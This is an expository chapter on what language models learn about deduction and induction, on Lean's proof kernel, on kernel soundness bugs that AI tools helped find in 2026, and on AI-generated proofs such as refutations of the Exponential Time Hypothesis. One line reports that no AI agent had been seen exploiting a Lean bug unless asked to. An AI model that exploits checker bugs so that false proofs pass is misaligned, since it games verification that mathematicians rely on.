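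## What do current AI systems fix, and what do they learn?

The coding agents in the previous section rewrote their own tools and checklists, but every conclusion they drew came from a language model they could not change. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Its designers did not write rules of deduction or induction into it, so any rules it follows came from training.

### Which parts the designers choose

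A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The designers choose the tokens, the architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers and the operations in each), the training text and the training procedure. Training gives the network's numbers, called weights, random starting values. It then measures the network's logarithmic loss on each token of the training text and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

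After enough training, a language model's weights hold both facts, such as that apples are fruit, and habits of inference, such as going from "all fruit have seeds" to "apples have seeds". NARS instead keeps its beliefs in memory and its rules in code.

A model's weights normally stay the same while people use it, but the model can still learn a new task from examples in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, this does not update the weights, so the effect lasts only as long as the examples remain in the input. In the terms of the first section, the designers installed a training procedure, training produced the rules of inference, and those rules then stay fixed. YKY would have his fixed rules, but nobody could write them out. Pearson would approve of how the system got its rules but not of its inability to revise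 them afterwards.

### What the networks learned about deduction

Researchers find out which rules a network has learned by testing it, often on syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Compare these two:

- All fruit are blue. All apples are fruit. So all apples are blue.
- All apples are fruit. Some fruit are red. So some apples are red.

The first argument is valid, although its conclusion is false. The second has a true conclusion but is invalid, because its premises would still be true if the only red fruit were cherries. People tend to accept believable conclusions and reject unbelievable ones, whether or not the argument is valid. Psychologists call this a content effect, or belief bias, and by 2024 researchers had found it in language models too.

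Researchers measure the effect by keeping the form of an argument and changing its subject. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) filled eight templates with 20 sets of words for each of three kinds of content: consistent with common sense, contrary to it, and nonsensical. Half of the resulting 480 problems were valid. A system that went only by form would do equally well on all three kinds of content.

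*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) labelled each syllogism separately for validity and believability, and found that most models did better when the two agreed. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites work by Balappanawar and colleagues, who found the same effect beyond syllogisms, across several rules for "and", "or" and "if".

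A research competition in 2026, SemEval Task 11, penalised the bias directly. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the formula, where CE is the size of the content effect:

Score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

A system with 95 percent accuracy and a content effect of 5 scores 34, while one with 70 percent accuracy and no content effect scores 70.

The same paper summarises a 2025 study of what happens inside a network as it completes syllogisms such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are …". The right answer is C, but B appears twice in the premises, so a network that simply repeated the most prominent term would answer B. The study found a three-stage circuit that suppresses B, the middle term, and uses parts of the network called mover heads to carry information to the answer. Wang's deduction rule also drops the middle term, so training had produced something close to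 a step that he wrote by hand. But other parts of the network, which encode beliefs about the world, interfered with this circuit. This interference is a plausible source of the content effect, and it cannot affect Wang's rule, which depends only on the positions of the terms.

The bias is reasonable in some settings. Harman distinguishes implication from reasoning, and someone whose premises imply that "all apples are blue" should probably doubt a premise instead of believing the conclusion. A network trained on ordinary text has seen far more writing about what is true than about what follows from what. But the bias still leads the network to the wrong answer when the question is about validity.

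These tests use short problems. Current models also find long proofs of research theorems, so belief bias does not prevent them from reasoning deductively. But small error rates matter more in a long argument. If a system gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a 1,000-step proof has a 37 percent chance of having no errors.

### What they learned about induction

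Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave language models the results of biased coin tosses and compared the models' predictions with those of Bayes' theorem. The models often started with a prior that favoured one side of the coin, but they broadly updated as the theorem requires once they were given some tosses. Most of the error came from the prior rather than the updating.

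Carnap's method of counting imaginary observations shows why such an error fades. Suppose a model starts as if it had seen seven heads and three tails, so it gives heads a probability of 70 percent. The coin lands heads 30 percent of the time. After 100 tosses with 30 heads, the model's estimate is (7 + 30)/(10 + 100), or about 34 percent. A model that started with five heads and five tails would estimate about 32 percent. The gap between the two estimates has shrunk from 20 points to less than two.

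Gupta and colleagues also found that showing a model coin tosses influenced it more than telling it how biased the coin was. Similarly, Harry could not learn to instantiate by being told the principle, but did better with a coach.

One explanation is that the model treats the text so far as evidence about which of many hidden "concepts" produced it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies this account, which others had tested on toy problems, to large models. If c stands for a concept, the probability of the next piece of text is

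P(next | text) = Σ P(next | c, text) P(c | text)

This is a mixture like Solomonoff's, except that the training text determines the concepts and their prior probabilities.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides a model's expected squared error into two parts. The first, the Bayes gap, is how far the model departs from the best possible Bayesian predictor. The second is the uncertainty about the task that even this predictor would have, which shrinks as examples accumulate. For a coin whose bias could equally be anything from 0 to 1, the second part is 0.083 before any tosses, 0.014 after ten and 0.0016 after 100. Better training can reduce only the first part. The best possible predictor is defined relative to a range of tasks, so a model that matched it could still do badly on a task outside that range, like any other misspecified learner.

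The match with Bayes' theorem is also imperfect. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) indicates in its title that a model can agree with the theorem on average without agreeing in each case. The order of the data is one likely source of disagreement. A Bayesian with exchangeable beliefs ignores order, but a transformer receives each token's position along with the token, and nothing in its design makes its predictions independent of position. This sensitivity to order also lets it continue 0101…, which Carnap's rule cannot do.

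Training can produce something close to Bayesian updating without anyone programming Bayes' theorem into the model. But nobody can look up the model's prior, so Gupta and colleagues had to infer it from experiments with coins.

### Lean and its kernel

Lean, a programming language that some mathematicians use to write proofs, has the opposite arrangement. A small part of it, the kernel, checks every step by fixed rules. The kernel has to be correct, but the programs that help people write proofs can contain any number of mistakes, because the kernel should reject any step that doesn't follow.

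In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof of it is an object of that type, so checking a proof means checking that an object has the right type. Suppose that `law` is a proof that every apple dropped on stone bruises, and `fell` is a proof that somebody dropped apple7 on stone. The complete proof that apple7 bruises is

`law apple7 fell`

The kernel treats `law` as a function. Given apple7, `law` returns a proof that apple7 bruises if dropped. Given `fell` as well, it returns a proof that apple7 bruises. The kernel rejects `law apple8 fell` because `fell` is about apple7. Universal instantiation and modus ponens, the two rules that the minimal interpreter needed, are thus both function application in Lean.

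The kernel's other main rules are these:

- To prove "if P, then Q", write a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. "For every x" works the same way.
- Expressions that calculate to the same result, such as 2 + 2 and 4, can replace each other.
- A user can define a new type by listing the ways to build its members, and the kernel then supplies a matching rule of proof. For the natural numbers, built from zero by adding one, the rule is mathematical induction (which, despite its name, is a form of deduction).

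Most mathematics in Lean also uses three standard axioms. The first, `propext`, makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second, `Quot.sound`, lets mathematicians treat related objects as one, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. The third, `Classical.choice`, supplies a member of any collection known to have one, without giving a way to find it. Lean's *Axioms and Computation* calls this principle "entirely antithetical to a computational interpretation", and intuitionists dislike proofs that rely on it for the same reason.

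Excluded middle follows from the three axioms together and is not one of the kernel's rules, so anyone who objects to it can do without those axioms. Lean's reference manual describes a command that lists every axiom a proof depends on, including any a user has added. A reader can therefore see what each theorem assumes, but nobody can do this for a conclusion that comes from a network's weights.

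### When the kernel has a bug

Sound rules don't help if the program applying them has a bug. Few such bugs turned up in Lean's kernel for many years, but AI models became good at finding them in 2026. On July 22, release notes for Lean (2026) announced a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of "False", and therefore of anything.

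Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, we always reach 1 if we start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to how Lean's kernel handled types that contain themselves inside other types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. For such a type, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary type. Some parameters disappeared in the process, so the kernel never checked them, and a malformed expression used as one of these parameters could lead to a proof of False.

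On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour.

Users can run a proof through a second checker written by other people. The best known, nanoda, should have caught this bug, since its code checked the neglected position. But the version from a week earlier had an unrelated bug that let it accept an expression used in the disproof. If two checkers each passed one bad proof in 1,000, and did so independently, both would pass only one in a million. That calculation doesn't apply to a proof designed to defeat both, or to checkers that share part of their design. For example, lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because it copied the kernel's treatment of these types.

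In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He thinks the real fault is that Lean builds too much into its kernel. Isabelle and similar systems construct recursive types and functions from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel, where a mistake in the construction cannot produce a false theorem. Paulson has done much of this work himself and admits that it is tedious.

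Paulson is right that a smaller kernel leaves fewer places for bugs, and Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* shows how an added convenience can cause trouble. It combines a wrong definition of recursion on the natural numbers with a checker's built-in shortcut for arithmetic on specific numbers. The two give different answers, which yields a proof of False, and nanoda accepted that proof until somebody repaired the program. But Paulson's case against second checkers looks weaker now. Two days after he made it, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using an AI specialised in cybersecurity, had found more mistakes in the official kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Paulson's historical claim may still hold, because these mistakes were found in a deliberate search and not in a proof that anybody was relying on.

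A better remedy is to prove that the checker is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. Claude also proved that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can never accept a proof of False if that set theory is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable. The official kernel checked Claude's proof. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into machine instructions could still cause errors, so Breitner used AI to translate the checker into the programming language Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm.

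Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. He also says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

None of these repairs changed a rule of inference. De Moura calls the Collatz bug a mistake in the implementation, not a flaw in the theory. But his team could fix it in an hour only because they could edit the kernel. Neither YKY nor Pearson considered this arrangement, in which maintainers can change the kernel but people submitting proofs cannot.

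### Learned search and fixed checking

A language model and a kernel can work together as follows:

1. Somebody writes the statement to be proved in Lean.
2. The model writes a candidate proof.
3. The kernel accepts it or rejects it, and Lean reports where a rejected proof went wrong.
4. The model uses the report to try again.

The model can be wrong most of the time and still produce a proof that passes. If one attempt in 1,000 is a correct proof, 5,000 independent attempts have a 99 percent chance of including one, and the kernel will identify it. Without a checker, a person would have to read thousands of plausible but incorrect proofs to find it. The model's patterns of inference, including any belief bias, affect how long the search takes but not which proofs pass.

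OpenAI released the results of a very large search in October 2026. *Open No More* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, reports 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, and another gives a faster way to multiply matrices. Both have Lean versions. The AI solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it was given.

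Nearly half of the papers came with some Lean code. Three of the papers without any have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. A proof-checking kernel is very good at catching such errors.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Later that month, another result removed an assumption that many theorems had relied on. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to "true" or "false" so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause has three entries, as in "a or b or not c". Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts, about a million for 20 variables and a million billion for 50.

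In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time. Under a stronger version, SETH, no algorithm can improve much on 2^n as the clauses get longer.

OpenAI announced a proof on October 26 that ETH is false, with a Lean version, and Anthropic released its own soon afterwards. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also by Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a minor factor, it is

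2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

The fraction log log n / √(log n) approaches zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore the constant hidden in the O, it is 1/2 when n is 2^256 and 1/16 when n is 2^65,536. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's settings that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so the algorithm refutes the hypothesis but will not speed up any real calculation. Simpler refutations followed within days, and John D. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported another a month later.

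Computer scientists had used ETH and SETH to prove theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, then X". One concerns the orthogonal vectors problem: given N lists of 0s and 1s, find two that never have a 1 in the same place. Comparing every pair takes about N² steps. The theorem says that if SETH is true, no algorithm takes only N^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε above zero, once the lists are long enough. The main idea of the proof is to turn a SAT problem into lists:

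1. Split the n variables into two halves. Each half has 2^(n/2) possible assignments.
2. For each of these assignments, write a list with one digit per clause: 0 if the assignment satisfies the clause, and 1 if it doesn't.
3. Look for one list from each half with no 1 in the same place. Together, the two assignments then satisfy every clause.

An algorithm that found such a pair in N^1.8 steps would therefore solve the SAT problem in roughly 2^(0.9n), which SETH rules out.

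SETH implies ETH and ETH is false, so SETH is false. The three steps above are still correct, and so is the theorem. Fortnow points out that the failure of ETH and SETH doesn't make their consequences false. Inferring "not X" from "if H, then X" and "not H" would be a fallacy. A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors may or may not exist, and the theorem no longer gives a reason to think it doesn't. In classical logic, a conditional with a false "if" part is true whatever comes after "then", so this one now carries no information about X.

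The refutation did little damage because researchers had stated ETH as a premise. If the builders of a Lean library had instead added it as an axiom to avoid repeating it, then after October 26 the library would have contained both ETH and a proof of its negation, and so a proof of every statement. Its users would have had to remove the axiom and find out which theorems could be proved without it. As a premise, ETH could fail without affecting any rule or any other theorem. This supports YKY on deduction and gives a designer a practical reason to keep doubtful assumptions out of the part of the system that is hard to change.

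People had believed in hypotheses like ETH for reasons that no kernel could check. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from about two years earlier on a similar conjecture about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The draft gives two reasons to believe that a much faster algorithm doesn't exist: many people have looked for one without success, and the writer thinks there isn't one. It describes the first reason as "not mathematical evidence".

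The failure to find a fast algorithm is inductive evidence that none exists, and how strong it is depends on how good the searchers are. Suppose we start with even odds that a fast algorithm exists. If people had a 99 percent chance of finding one by now if one exists, their failure raises our confidence that there is none to 99 percent. If they had only a 50 percent chance, our confidence rises to just 67 percent. The difference comes entirely from what we assume about the searchers, and new kinds of searcher joined in 2026.

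### What a proof checker cannot check

A kernel can establish that a formal statement has a proof, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant. Xena gives an attempt to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then a^n + b^n ≠ c^n. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A false statement like this has no proof, so a worse error is a statement that is true and provable but weaker than its author intended.

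For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. For ETH, Szeider compared the formal statement with the intended one and found it correct, although its bound is slightly weaker.

Such comparisons aren't always feasible. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. A reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions just to understand the statement. Xena's author had not met anyone who had checked them all carefully, and thought the strongest evidence that they are right was that the proof succeeded. This inference is abductive, because correct definitions would explain why the proof works.

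A Lean proof may also differ from the written argument it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. They also show that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. The mismatch between the two proofs matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written one or build on its steps. It casts less doubt on the theorem, since a valid formal proof of a correctly translated statement establishes it even if the steps differ from the written ones.

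A kernel cannot check conclusions that rest on evidence. Con-leche's guarantee assumes that a certain set theory is consistent, and mathematicians trust set theory partly because nobody has found a contradiction in it after about a century of use. People trusted ETH for a similar reason, though set theory has been tested for longer and much more broadly.

The kernel likewise accepts `law apple7 fell` whether or not apples bruise, because `law` is given as an assumption. A programmer could write Carnap's rule in Lean and have the kernel confirm that, when λ is 2, the rule gives a probability of 101/102 that the next apple is red after 100 red ones. The kernel would also confirm the corresponding figure for λ = 20, but it can't determine which value suits the orchard.
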